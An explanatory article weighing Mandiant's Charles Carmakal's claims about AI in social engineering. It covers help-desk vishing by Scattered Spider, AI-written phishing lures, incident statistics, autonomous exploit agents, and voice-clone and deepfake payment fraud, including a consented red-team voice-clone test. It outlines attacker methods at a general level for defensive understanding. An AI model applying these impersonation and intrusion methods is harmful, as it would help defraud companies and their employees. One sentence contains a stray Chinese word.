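# Charles Carmakal on AI-enabled phishing, deepfakes and voice cloning in social engineering

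## Carmakal and the help-desk attacks made by human callers

Social engineering means deceiving a person, rather than defeating the technology, to get into a system or obtain money. Phishing does this with messages that trick the recipient into giving up credentials, running software or paying money. Voice phishing (vishing) does it over the telephone, with a human or synthetic voice. Generative AI can write fluent messages and use recordings of a person to build a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like that person. It can also make a deepfake, which is synthetic audio or, more often, video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. It is hard to know how often criminals use AI in these ways because few victims publish how an intruder got in. The investigators whom victims call afterwards are best placed to tell.

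Charles Carmakal is chief technology officer of Mandiant, the incident-response business that Google owns. In an episode of the FBI podcast *Ahead of the Threat*, recorded in 2024 and released in January 2025, he said he leads a team of consultants and incident responders. He spends about a third of his time helping clients' executives and boards before or during an incident, a third speaking publicly and a third running the business. He therefore draws on experience of real break-ins, but only those where the victim called Mandiant.

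Carmakal also represents a company that sells security services. When the podcast's hosts asked him for advice, he put a red-team exercise first (testers attack the company as a criminal would) and a tabletop exercise second (managers talk through a simulated incident). Mandiant runs tabletop exercises for its clients' boards. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) includes a "Contact Mandiant" pitch for its services beside the advice. This is a reason to check his account against court papers and government advisories, and there are a fair number of both on telephone attacks.

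### From the first call to the ransom note

In a help-desk attack, the attacker calls IT support, poses as an employee, and asks for a password or login factor to be reset. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) stops a thief who has only the password, because it requires a second factor, such as a code or a hardware key. But a help desk can replace both in one conversation.

The attackers start preparing well before that conversation. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory written with Canadian, Australian and British counterparts and updated on 29 July 2025, gives the fullest public description of this preparation. The attackers look up an employee's role on business websites and social media, and add personal details from leaked databases and commercial intelligence tools. Then they telephone, usually several times. They use the early calls only to learn what the help desk requires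 before it will reset a password. In further calls, to employees as well as the help desk, they collect that information about the chosen employee. They then ask the help desk to reset the password or to move the employee's MFA to a device they control.

On the podcast, Carmakal focused on the call itself. Someone who sounds like a colleague asks for help, and the help desk grants the reset after a few identity questions whose answers criminals can often find. He recalled Canadian help-desk staff who were so eager to help that they coached a caller who had got nearly every answer wrong.

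From then on the attacker logs in as the employee. Carmakal described intruders who created virtual machines in the victim's own cloud, without the company's security software on them, and used them to scan the network. They also used ordinary remote-access programs such as AnyDesk and TeamViewer. According to the FBI and CISA, the attackers search internal document sites for stored credentials, backups and login instructions, copy data out in bulk, and sometimes encrypt the victim's servers.

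The last step is extortion. In Carmakal's cases, attackers sent employees messages containing their home addresses and threatened "swatting", a false report of a violent crime that sends armed police to the victim's door. Some victims were swatted. Others received packages, generally something harmless such as flowers. As of the 2024 recording, he said, Mandiant had seen no such threat lead to actual violence.

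A US prosecution provides dates and quantities for one such attack. The Justice Department's summer 2026 press release, *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland*, concerns Peter Stokes, a 19-year-old citizen of the United States and Estonia. Prosecutors link his alleged group to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. The release gives little detail on how the intruders got in, but Cardiet (2026), in *The FBI wrote down the Scattered Spider playbook*, went through the 35-page complaint step by step for Vectra AI, which sells threat detection.

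According to the FBI, attackers called a luxury retailer's help desk from two Google Voice numbers on or about 12 May 2025. They posed as employees and asked for new passwords and new MFA devices. Within two to three hours they had access to three accounts, two of which belonged to IT administrators. Over three days they copied at least 77 gigabytes of data. The retailer's security team stopped their attempt to deploy ransomware, but they sent a ransom note on 15 May and later demanded about $8 million. The retailer paid nothing but lost at least $2 million to disruption and repairs. These allegations have not been tried in court. As Cardiet points out, the attackers got in through a phone call and a reset, without using malware or a software flaw.

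### UNC3786, LAPSUS$ and Scattered Spider

On the FBI podcast, Carmakal traced this style of attack through three groups that Mandiant treats as distinct. The earliest, which he dated to 2021, is UNC3786 ("UNC" is Mandiant's label for an uncategorised group). Someone he called a "Western-speaking individual" would phone an executive or a help-desk worker and ask them to install a remote-management tool. The attackers then downloaded whatever was on that computer and began extorting the company within a few days. Mandiant found no ransomware in these cases and little other malware. Strictly, this was voice phishing and not yet a help-desk attack, because the caller wanted software installed rather than a password reset.

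Carmakal traces the help-desk reset request to LAPSUS$ in 2022. Its members phoned help desks to have credentials reset, or talked people into typing a username and password into a website. They also used passwords stolen by malware on employees' home computers. During the pandemic, many employees had signed in to their browsers at work with personal accounts, which copied their work passwords to those computers. Some LAPSUS$ members extorted money, but Carmakal thought most wanted to brag, and one wanted to own the largest collection of stolen source code he could get. One member, probably 15 or 16 at the time, joined the conference call Mandiant was using to respond to his intrusion and shared his screen. He was working by hand, but he moved between the victim's systems so fast that it felt automated, and the investigators had to slow the recording down to see what he had opened.

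Mandiant first noticed Scattered Spider, which it tracks as UNC3944, in mid-2022. Carmakal said the group's early aim was SIM swapping, which moves a victim's phone number to the attacker's device so that calls and text codes go there. The group broke into outsourcing firms to reach telephone companies, then used that access to take over individual numbers. It首先 used the numbers to get into bank and cryptocurrency accounts, and later to attack victims' employers. An attacker who held an employee's number went to the company's self-service reset page, requested a one-time code by text and chose a new password, without having to talk to the help desk. Mandiant's report on the group, *Why Are You Texting Me?* (2023), likewise describes text-message phishing and phone-based deception as the group's persistent methods.

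Criminals also use swapped phone numbers to threaten people. Thubron's *Ransomware criminals use children's phone numbers to coerce payments from parents* reports what Carmakal said about this in May 2024 at the RSA Conference, a security-industry meeting in San Francisco. He said criminals had taken over the phone numbers of executives' children and then called the executives. On the podcast he gave UNC3786 as an example of a group that did this. The parent sees a call from their child, answers, and hears a stranger, which is frightening even if nobody imitates the child's voice.

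Carmakal cautioned on the podcast that people in the industry often use "Scattered Spider" for many different actors. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Scattered Spider’s Structure More Like a Cybercrime Collective* that analysts at the security firm Group-IB go further and regard it as a decentralised set of independent clusters. This fits Carmakal's description of members who are friends one week and enemies the next. As a result, a victim company may pay one member for a promise of silence and then hear from another who feels cheated of his share.

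### The accent argument

According to Cybersecurity Dive, Carmakal described these intruders at a briefing during the 2023 RSA Conference as teenagers and people in their twenties from the United States and Britain. They typically spoke English as a first language, and he called them incredibly effective social engineers. On the podcast, co-host Jamil Farshchi, Equifax's security chief, asked him why the "Western-speaking" part mattered so much.

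Carmakal said that about ten years earlier, companies often let penetration testers, who are paid to attack them and report weak points, phone staff and try to manipulate them. The companies later reasoned that most criminals who broke into Western organisations were Eastern European, and that a heavy Russian or Ukrainian accent would immediately make an American employee suspicious. Telephone deception no longer seemed a realistic threat, so many organisations stopped testing for it and building defences against it.

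A few years later, some young people, who Carmakal said on this occasion were in the United States, discovered that they could phone a company and pass for a 24-year-old on its IT team. They were convincing, he said, "because they actually were 24 years old". They invented a technical excuse, sent the employee to a website and collected the login. By his account, the callers used an old technique against companies that had decided nobody would try it.

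He gave no figures for how many companies dropped such tests, so this half of the argument rests on his recollection. The other half, about who the callers were, has better support. Krebs (2026), in *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*, identified the two men who admitted the August 2024 attack on Transport for London as Thalha Jubair, 20, from East London, and Owen Flowers, 18, from Walsall. In September 2025, the US Justice Department separately accused Jubair of taking part in at least 120 intrusions that brought in at least $115 million in ransoms. He allegedly called company help desks and convinced employees to reset passwords (Fortune, 2025). He has not admitted the American charges.

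The argument also holds for languages other than English. In 2026 a hacker stole the personal information of more than six million people from the Dutch telephone company Odido, using a call to a customer-support agent and a fake login page. Whittaker (2026) reported in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* that the Dutch police later released a reconstruction with the real voice of the caller, who spoke Dutch, in the hope that someone would recognise him. The security researcher Troy Hunt commented in September 2026: "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page."

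Nothing Carmakal describes these groups doing requires AI either. When Farshchi asked what might come next, Carmakal brought up synthetic voices, but said the people using them were not necessarily Scattered Spider.

### Hired callers in 2026

Carmakal closed the podcast by thanking the FBI and its partners for arrests that had brought a notable drop in Scattered Spider intrusions during 2024. The drop did not last. The attack in the Stokes complaint dates from May 2025, and the agencies issued the July 2025 advisory because they had found new methods, including posing as employees when contacting help desks.

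In early 2026 Carmakal warned of another campaign, under the name of the extortion group ShinyHunters. According to KBI.Media's *Mandiant Warns of Active ShinyHunters Vishing Campaign Targeting Enterprise Identity Systems*, he said attackers were using "evolved vishing techniques" to capture single sign-on credentials, which open many applications with one login, and to enrol their own devices in victims' MFA. *Dialing for Data* (2026), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers voice phishing by groups tied to "the Com", the loose criminal scene to which ShinyHunters belongs. IntelFusions' summary of that research, *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026), reports that the attacks accelerated sharply around August 2026. The callers posed as IT support, and their targets were mostly in the United States, Britain and Australia.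 Native English speakers would find it easiest to pose as IT staff in those countries, but many rich companies are also based there.

Some of these groups were recruiting people to make the calls. *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLH) Kicks Off Campaign to Recruit Women* (Miller-Osborn, 2026), written for the monitoring company Dataminr, describes a message the company detected on a public Telegram board on 22 February. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, an alliance of members of the three groups in its name, was looking for women to phone IT help desks. It offered $500 to $1,000 upfront per call and promised a script. In a variant of the accent argument, Dataminr guessed that help-desk staff may have learned to be wary of a certain kind of young man, and that a woman's voice would not fit that pattern.

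The price suggests that at least one prominent group still thought in February 2026 that people made these calls better than software did. Carmakal said on the podcast that a colleague had made a passable copy of his voice for about $10. A group that trusted software to imitate a woman's voice throughout a live conversation with a suspicious technician would have had little need to offer fifty times as much for a person.

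Dataminr saw the offer but did not see a payment, so little more can be concluded from it. Criminals may also be paying for someone else to take the risk, as well as for a voice. The Odido appeal shows what that risk is, and it gives criminals a reason to prefer a synthetic voice once one is good enough. A hired caller could also use voice-changing software.

Investigators who have looked at the calls provide firmer evidence. Google Cloud's report on UNC6671, an extortion group that runs a leak site called BlackFile, found that "callers" hired by the group typically made the calls, often to employees' personal mobile phones, which company security tools do not cover. *Hackers Target Blackstone, CME and Other Wall Street Firms in Phone-Based Scam* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the group's campaign against large financial firms that August. Silent Push's *SLSH Malicious "Supergroup" Targeting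 100+ Organizations via Live Phishing Panels*, an alert about the same alliance that advertised for women, also calls the alliance's voice phishing "human-led".

Whittaker, who has covered such groups for years and hears from some of them directly, wrote in September 2026 that the top voice-phishing hackers do not use AI. What hackers say about their own methods is weak evidence, but it agrees with what the investigators found. He allowed that AI might later make such attacks easier for less able criminals. If Carmakal is right about accents, those with the most to gain would be the foreign criminals who companies once assumed could never make these calls.

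## AI-written phishing and what Mandiant's incident counts show

Clumsy grammar in an email used to give a foreign criminal away, as an accent can on the telephone, but language models have largely removed that clue. Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025) described scammers who do not speak English using chatbots to write messages without typing errors. It is harder to tell whether such messages have let more intruders into companies.

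### What a language model changes in a lure

Much of the public evidence comes from Google's threat analysts, who work with Mandiant and track how hackers use Gemini, Google's AI model. In the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), they wrote that people had long relied on poor grammar, awkward sentences and missing cultural context to recognise phishing messages. Attackers can now have a model write in the local language and match the professional tone of the organisation they are imitating. The model can also translate the victim's reply and explain unfamiliar phrases in it, so attackers can correspond in a language they cannot read.

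A message to one particular person also needs facts about that person's job, colleagues and current business. Collecting them by hand takes time, which is one reason most phishing went out in bulk. A model can quickly assemble a profile from public information. The May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers asking models for the hierarchy of a large company's finance, security or personnel department, and for its relationships with outside firms. One attacker asked for the exact make and model of a target's computer and for photographs of the person using it.

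Models can also exchange several believable messages with a victim before the attacker sends anything malicious, a tactic Google calls "rapport-building phishing". By then the victim has some reason to trust the sender. An opening message without a link or attachment also gives a mail filter little to inspect.

APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond. The group also used Gemini to look up official email addresses, research possible business partners to find a credible reason to write, and translate text in both directions. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not report how many people answered.

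In another case, UNC6418, a group the analysts have not tied to any country, used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This is good evidence that AI helped to choose the targets. Google did not say that Gemini wrote the messages, or that anyone fell for them.

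Google's analysts judged overall in February that they had not yet seen government-backed hackers gain any breakthrough capability from AI. They may be missing a good deal, because Google sees most clearly what people ask its own model, and an attacker who runs an open model on his own computer leaves no such record.

A search of written coverage found no remarks by Carmakal on AI-written lures, grammar or translation. The claims above come from Google's analysts. Carmakal's colleague Jurgen Kutscher, the vice president for Mandiant's consulting business, wrote in *New Mandiant AI security report* (2026) that attackers at first used AI mainly to draft phishing emails and troubleshoot code.

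### Carmakal's judgement in April 2025

In an interview at Google's cloud conference in April 2025, Carmakal said Mandiant responds to "north of a thousand incidents every year" and that, across this caseload, "AI hasn't meaningfully enabled an adversary to break into an organization" (ITPro, *Foreign AI model launches may have improved trust in US AI developers*, 2025).

According to ITPro, he said attackers used AI mostly for simple things, such as saving time on research or asking which commands would open a hidden connection out of a victim's network. Among the most prominent malicious uses he had seen were the deepfakes and voice clones that North Korean job applicants use to disguise themselves. ITPro also paraphrased him as firmly believing that AI still helped defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of using models to find software flaws at a scale that people cannot manage.

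The claim about break-ins has much better support than the claim about defenders. Carmakal could check the claim about break-ins against many investigations, but testing the one about defenders requires a comparison with attacks that AI prevented, which never reach incident responders. He was also speaking at an event where Google announced a security product that uses AI agents.

His claim about break-ins can be true even if some attackers polished their emails with a chatbot, as long as they would have got in anyway. It also does not cover fraud without a break-in. In business email compromise, someone posing as an executive or supplier gets staff to send a payment to the wrong account. Sometimes a persuasive message is enough, so good writing may matter more there than in the intrusions Mandiant investigates.

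### The fall in email phishing

Carmakal's claims can be checked against Mandiant's yearly incident counts, though these come from his own company. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations between 1 January and 31 December 2025. Its percentages include only cases where investigators could identify the initial infection vector, the way the intruder first got in.

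Exploits (attacks on catalogued software flaws) accounted for 32% of Mandiant's cases, the largest share for the sixth year in a row. Voice phishing came second with 11%. Email phishing fell to 6%, after 22% in 2022, 17% in 2023 and 14% in 2024. Chatbots spread over the same period, so if they made phishing emails much more effective, that did not increase email phishing's share of the cases.

The pattern varies by region and type of system:

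| Investigations in 2025 | Exploits | Voice phishing | Email phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | 11% | 6% |
| Americas | 28% | 14% | 5% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 51% | 9% or less | 12% |
| Cloud systems | 6% | 23% | 15% |

In the Americas, email phishing's share of intrusions fell from 16% to 5% in a year. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it was still the second most common way attackers got in. This may be partly because English-speaking callers have fewer help desks to fool there, but Mandiant does not break its figures down by language.

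Phishing's share can fall even as lures improve, because an email's success depends on more than its wording. In *M-Trends 2026*, his summary of the findings, Kutscher (2026) linked the fall to improvements in automated defences. Mail filters can check the sender, links and attachments, so a filter that recognises a malicious link can block the message however well a model has written the text.

Phone calls avoid those filters but take more time and skill. Kutscher told CyberScoop that criminals make that effort when they expect a significant return (*The phone call is the new phishing email*, 2026). Mass emailing takes little effort and can be worthwhile even at a very low success rate. A criminal group that can talk its way past a help desk may have less use for email, even though its emails would now be better.

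Growth in other kinds of attack would lower email's share even if the number of email cases held steady, but it probably explains only a small part of this fall. According to CyberScoop, Mandiant's investigation hours rose about 11%, from 450,000 in 2024 to 500,000 in 2025. If the number of cases with a known vector grew at the same rate, the number of email intrusions fell by roughly half. This is a crude estimate, since some cases take far longer than others. Some of the change may also come from how Google's analysts refined their categories for the 2025 figures, to separate live conversations from one-way lures such as email.

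The 6% also understates how often email plays a part. In another 10% of cases, the intruder used a foothold that a different group had already established, and that group may have used a phishing email. Mandiant puts ClickFix, in which a web page persuades people to run a harmful command on their own computer, supposedly to fix a problem or prove they are human, under "other". Attackers also send phishing emails once they are inside, and a message from a colleague's real account is convincing even if it is poorly written. A group called UNC3203, for example, got into a company's Microsoft 365 system, set up rules to forward incoming mail to an outside address, and then sent phishing messages to people inside and outside the company.

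### Why the counts cannot show whether attackers used AI

Mandiant sorts intrusions by how the attacker got in, so a case in which an employee opens a malicious attachment counts as email phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. One group in the 2025 investigations, UNC6345, sent a PDF about employee rewards and benefits. A competent criminal could write such a message unaided or have a chatbot write it in seconds, and an investigator who recovers the email usually cannot tell which happened.

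Computer code sometimes contains clearer signs of AI use than a phishing email, because a three-line message about a benefits package has little room for them. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.

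Long exchanges with an AI model are also hard to classify. Mandiant treats email as a one-way lure and contrasts it with interactive attacks, in which a live person steers the conversation. A model that corresponds with a victim for a week fits neither description well, so Mandiant will have to decide where to count such attacks if they become common.

In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Kutscher repeated this in his summary. This assessment agrees with what Carmakal had said in April 2025 and extends it to the end of that year.

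For phishing, however, the contrast between AI and human failure is misleading, because an AI-written message may have caused the employee's error. Mandiant wrote in the same report that attackers increasingly use language models to move from mass email to personalised lures and long, trust-building exchanges. Its verdict therefore does not establish how many of the 6% involved a model.

The exploit figure supports Carmakal more clearly, at least on lures. In the 32% of cases that began with an exploited software flaw, the intruder did not have to deceive anyone to get in. Phishing emails were the initial way in for only about one in sixteen of Mandiant's 2025 cases, so AI-written emails could have started no more than that share.

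### Automated intrusion tools in 2026

Carmakal's judgement about the exploits themselves has become dated. CyberInsider (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google described a criminal who used a group of cooperating AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote with Mandiant and published on 30 October, discusses recent intrusions in which attackers automated much of the work with such tools.

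Google issued a broader warning on 16 November in a further edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*, Geller (2026) reported that attackers were moving from typing prompts by hand to using multi-agent systems that carry out an intrusion in stages. One campaign against aerospace organisations used a framework called Cairn.

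*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) described another system, exploit_agent, which Google found on an exposed server. It examines software updates to work out which flaws they fix, then writes attacks against computers whose owners have not yet installed the updates. It can try these attacks without a hacker directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked with the system, and some AI-generated exploits did not work.

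John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale". Greater speed can let them into companies that would otherwise have kept them out. If a company needs a week to install an update, and AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit the flaw from more than a week to a day, they can break in before the flaw is fixed.

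Carmakal's April 2025 statement should therefore not be used to describe late 2026. The search for his remarks found no later revision. Google's November warning also does little to settle whether AI helps defenders more, as he believes, since Hultquist said security teams would need more automation of their own to keep up.

The warning is less relevant to phishing, because these tools mainly attack software and do not need to fool an employee with a message. Their use would not stand out in Mandiant's yearly figures either, because a break-in through an unpatched flaw counts as an exploit whether exploit_agent or a person did it.

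## Cloned voices and deepfake video in fraud, hiring and help-desk calls

In January 2024 Carmakal showed a clone of his own voice called "Charlesbot 3000". A colleague at Mandiant had suggested making it, partly for fun, to see whether software could hold a conversation as Carmakal. The colleague cloned the voice from a talk by Carmakal on YouTube and connected it to a language model, which supplied the answers. Carmakal said on the FBI podcast later that year that this cost about $10 and took about ten minutes.

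The copy "sounded pretty much like me", Carmakal said, but it was slow to respond and enunciated some things differently from him. He said it is easy to make a basic copy of a voice but somewhat harder to make it flow like real conversation. His colleague works for a security company, so a beginner might need longer than ten minutes, but the materials were cheap and anyone could get them.

### How a recording becomes a voice that can converse

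A voice-cloning model learns from recordings what makes a person's speech recognisable, such as its pitch, tone and rhythm, and can then speak sentences the person never said. In *Whose Voice Is It Anyway?*, an article for Mandiant, Astranova and Issa (2024) describe the process as recording and processing audio and then training a model on it, and note that plenty of open-source software exists for this. They add that an attacker may also study how the person talks and write a script, because the right voice with the wrong vocabulary can still sound odd.

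In a conversation, something has to decide what the cloned voice says. In a setup like Charlesbot, one program turns the other person's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and the voice model reads it aloud. Each step takes time, so the listener hears a pause before every answer. A criminal can also do the talking himself while software changes his voice, which requires no language model but does require him to be a good actor.

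Jessica Barker, co-founder of the security company Cygenta, said in November 2026 that 12 seconds of recorded speech, or even five, can be enough to clone a voice very convincingly (Page, 2026, *Deepfakes attacks on the rise*). A recording that short could come from a voicemail greeting, so people who have never given a public talk are exposed too.

Delay has also fallen, at least in commercial products. In 2024, AI companies began to release models that take in and produce sound without converting it to text and back, and can answer about as quickly as a person. A search found no 2026 measurements of delay in the cloned voices that criminals use.

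### Fake executives who ask for money

When Carmakal discussed synthetic voices on the podcast, he was talking about fraud by criminals other than Scattered Spider. Companies had started to call Mandiant about a version of business email compromise that used synthetic voices or deepfakes.

In these cases, someone posing as an executive contacts a member of the finance team over WhatsApp and asks them to start a transfer, usually for an acquisition. Sometimes a Teams or Zoom call follows, and the employee sees what appears to be the chief financial officer or another senior colleague. An acquisition explains both the large sum and the need for secrecy. Using WhatsApp avoids the company's mail filters, and the video call reassures an employee who would have doubted a text message alone.

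Carmakal said Mandiant was handling a "relatively small" number of such cases but that he kept hearing about more of them. Mandiant probably sees only some of them, because a company that has wired money to a criminal needs its bank and the police first and may never hire investigators to examine its network.

In the best-known case, from early 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong sent more than $25 million to criminals who had used deepfake technology to pose as the company's chief financial officer on a video call (Lim, 2024, *Cybersecurity is now a ‘team sport’*). Deepfake video still seems to be the exception. Barker told Page that attackers use cloned voices more often and generally save deepfake video for specific, valuable targets.

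A US indictment describes a fraud that allegedly lasted much longer. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), a press release of 5 November, names Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.) Prosecutors accuse them of taking part in a scheme that defrauded companies worldwide of more than $129 million. Police arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain in June and August 2026 and Sheetrit in Britain that September. Extradition requests are pending, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

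Prosecutors say the scheme ran from 2024 to 2026 and worked in two stages (Li, 2026, *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*). First, someone posing as a company executive told an employee that he needed help with a confidential financial matter. He then sent the employee to lawyers at a major international law firm, whom the group also impersonated. One of the supposed lawyers eventually told the employee where to wire the money.

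Much of this allegedly depended on acting. Markovic (2026), in *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses*, reports that Soall mostly played British lawyers. He kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with lines to discourage victims from talking to colleagues. Prosecutors say the group used AI to imitate both executives and lawyers. AI would have mattered more for the executives, because an employee may know the chief executive's voice well, while an outside lawyer is usually a stranger and only has to sound like a lawyer.

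Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that the press release does not specify which tools the group used or how the imitation worked. It is therefore unclear whether the alleged fake executives could talk freely on video or only played short prepared clips.

Prosecutors list losses for six victims:

| Alleged victim | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
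| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11.6 million |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5.2 million |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4.8 million |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4.6 million |
| Hospital system, California | $3.0 million |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2.7 million |

These add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total. If the charges are true, a fairly small number of successful calls can cause large losses, so Carmakal's "relatively small" does not imply that the losses are small. The scheme closely resembles the one he described in 2024, including the secret transaction, although nothing links Mandiant to the case.

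### North Korean job applicants

Some job applicants also use deepfakes and voice clones to hide who they are. In April 2025 Carmakal told ITPro that more than a thousand North Koreans were applying for jobs at Western organisations and getting them. He said they mostly do the work, collect their pay and use it to fund a nuclear programme. He ranked their use of deepfakes and voice clones among the most prominent malicious uses of AI he had seen.

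A job applicant's disguise is easier to produce than an imitation of a colleague, because the interviewer has never met the applicant. The face and voice only have to seem real and fit the identity on the application, whereas a fake finance chief has to fool someone who may speak to the real one every week. But the applicant has to keep up the disguise for longer, through interviews and then meetings with colleagues.

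AI is only part of the deception. Carmakal said that helpers in the United States collect the work laptops and other company materials for the applicants. Some go to the office with fake identity documents and pose as the new employee. He did not say how many of the thousand or more workers had used a deepfake or a cloned voice, and some may have used only borrowed identities and helpers.

These workers can do more harm than drawing a salary under a false name. In 2024, according to ITPro, the security company KnowBe4 accidentally hired a North Korean who quickly began installing malware on his work computer. Google's analysts had also warned that such workers were spreading to European companies and extorting employers.

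In the same interview, Carmakal judged that AI had not meaningfully helped attackers break in. That is compatible with these hires if he did not count them as break-ins, since the employer gives the worker a laptop and a login. But the distinction matters little to a company trying to protect its data, because a person it would never knowingly have hired is inside its network.

### Google's claim about cloned executives

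The Scattered Spider callers Carmakal described used their own voices, and he has not said that attackers use cloned voices to get help desks to reset logins. SiliconANGLE's *Healthcare becomes prime target for cyberattacks* quoted him in September 2024 as saying that, across about 1,300 security events a year, attackers mostly did not use generative AI to break in. He said they perhaps used it to write better phishing emails, a subject he has generally not discussed.

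On 11 June 2026, Carmakal's colleague Tom McWalters of Google Cloud wrote in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter* that attackers build deepfakes of executives from public recordings and use them in high-pressure calls to help desks. He attributed the claim to research by Google Threat Intelligence Group and to Mandiant's work with clients. Executives make good targets because they speak at conferences, give interviews and present company results to investors.

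That is a better basis than most warnings about deepfakes have, because Mandiant's investigators see incidents that never become public. But McWalters did not name a victim or give a date or number of cases, and the call he described in detail was hypothetical. The Mandiant figure he cited for voice phishing against cloud systems includes both human and synthetic voices.

He also overstated his case when he wrote that attackers no longer use complex technical exploits to break in. *M-Trends 2026*, the Mandiant report he cited, listed exploits as the most common way intruders got in. This makes it harder to treat his sentence about cloned executives as a careful summary of Mandiant's cases.

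A search found no documented case of a named company's help desk resetting a login for a caller using an executive's cloned voice, and no later statement by Carmakal on the subject. Such cases may still exist, because Mandiant keeps its clients' affairs confidential. In March 2026, Kutscher told CyberScoop that these attacks require "impersonation skills", especially when the attacker contacts the help desk. His remark fits people speaking in their own voices better, though it does not exclude someone speaking through voice-changing software.

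A cloned voice would add little to many help-desk attacks. In a large company, the technician has never heard most employees speak, so a caller posing as an accountant only needs to sound plausible. Impersonating an executive is different, because the technician may know the executive's voice from company meetings and may be reluctant to keep an important person waiting.

Foreign criminals could benefit more from a synthetic voice that copies nobody in particular, because it could remove the accent barrier. That reason is an inference from what Carmakal said on a podcast, where he talked about accents and about his cloned voice but did not connect the two.

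The inference is reasonable. Any fluent American or British voice would work, and a language model can supply natural English. The caller would still have to answer the identity questions and explain any odd pauses. The North Korean applicants are the closest thing to a real example, because Carmakal said they use voice clones to get past Western employers, but he described this as hiding their identity and did not mention accents.

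### Mandiant's test on a consenting client

Mandiant's red team has shown that a cloned voice can help an attacker get into a company. Astranova and Issa describe a late 2023 test on a client that had agreed to the exercise. With explicit permission, the team cloned the voice of a member of the client's security staff, reaching what their article calls "a passable level of realism". The team then looked for employees who were likely to recognise the voice and had the access it wanted. It also disguised the number it was calling from.

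After several calls went to voicemail or otherwise failed, a security administrator answered, "Hey boss, what's up?" He reported to the person whose voice the team had copied. The caller said there was a problem with the settings of the administrator's VPN client, the program that connects his computer to the company network. The story was believable because the company's VPN provider had recently had a global outage. The administrator ignored warnings from his browser and from Windows, then downloaded and ran the testers' program.

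The test was demanding in some respects, because the administrator worked in security and knew the voice, and the team used 2023 technology. He still did something his computer had warned him against. The clone did not have to be perfect, because the request was also a familiar kind and came at a moment when it made sense.

It is less clear how much the clone contributed. The administrator said "Hey boss" as he answered, so the disguised number may have convinced him before he had heard much of the voice. The VPN outage would also have helped a human impersonator. Mandiant would have needed to make similar calls without a clone to separate these effects. The method can work, but its success rate can't be estimated from one success.

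The exercise was also closer to the payment frauds Carmakal describes than to a help-desk attack, because someone posing as a boss gave instructions to a subordinate who knew the boss's voice.

Astranova and Issa also describe how intruders could use cloned voices after getting in. Someone posing as a help-desk worker could record a network administrator during a call, clone the voice and use it to deceive the administrator's colleagues. An intruder could also clone voices from voicemails or recorded meetings found on a compromised computer. They present these as possibilities and give no cases. If criminals did this, Mandiant's figures for how intruders first got in would not include it, because the cloned voice would come later in the attack.

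### How many companies report deepfake calls

A survey by the research firm Gartner suggests that deepfake calls had become fairly common by September 2026. Of the chief information security officers surveyed, 41% reported at least one social engineering incident in the past 12 months that involved a deepfake on an audio call with an employee. For video calls the figure was 36%, according to Markovic.

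Older methods remained more common. Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, reports that 79% of security chiefs had seen email phishing or business email compromise, and 58% had seen voice phishing or malicious text messages. These percentages do not measure the number of attacks, so a company that received one deepfake call counts the same in the 41% as one that received a hundred.

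The results are hard to weigh without the number of respondents and the exact question. News reports also differ, with Markovic writing of incidents and Kobie of attempts. Many of the calls may have failed, and a failed call gives a company no reason to hire Mandiant. Gartner's 41% is therefore compatible with Carmakal's small number of cases in 2024, even before allowing for two years of growth.

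Security chiefs can also misclassify the incidents they count. An employee who has just sent money to a criminal may find it less embarrassing to blame a perfect copy of the boss's voice than a human mimic on a bad line, and unless someone recorded the call, the company may have no way to check. Conversely, a company that never realises a voice was synthetic will report an ordinary phone scam.

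## Checking callers and protecting accounts

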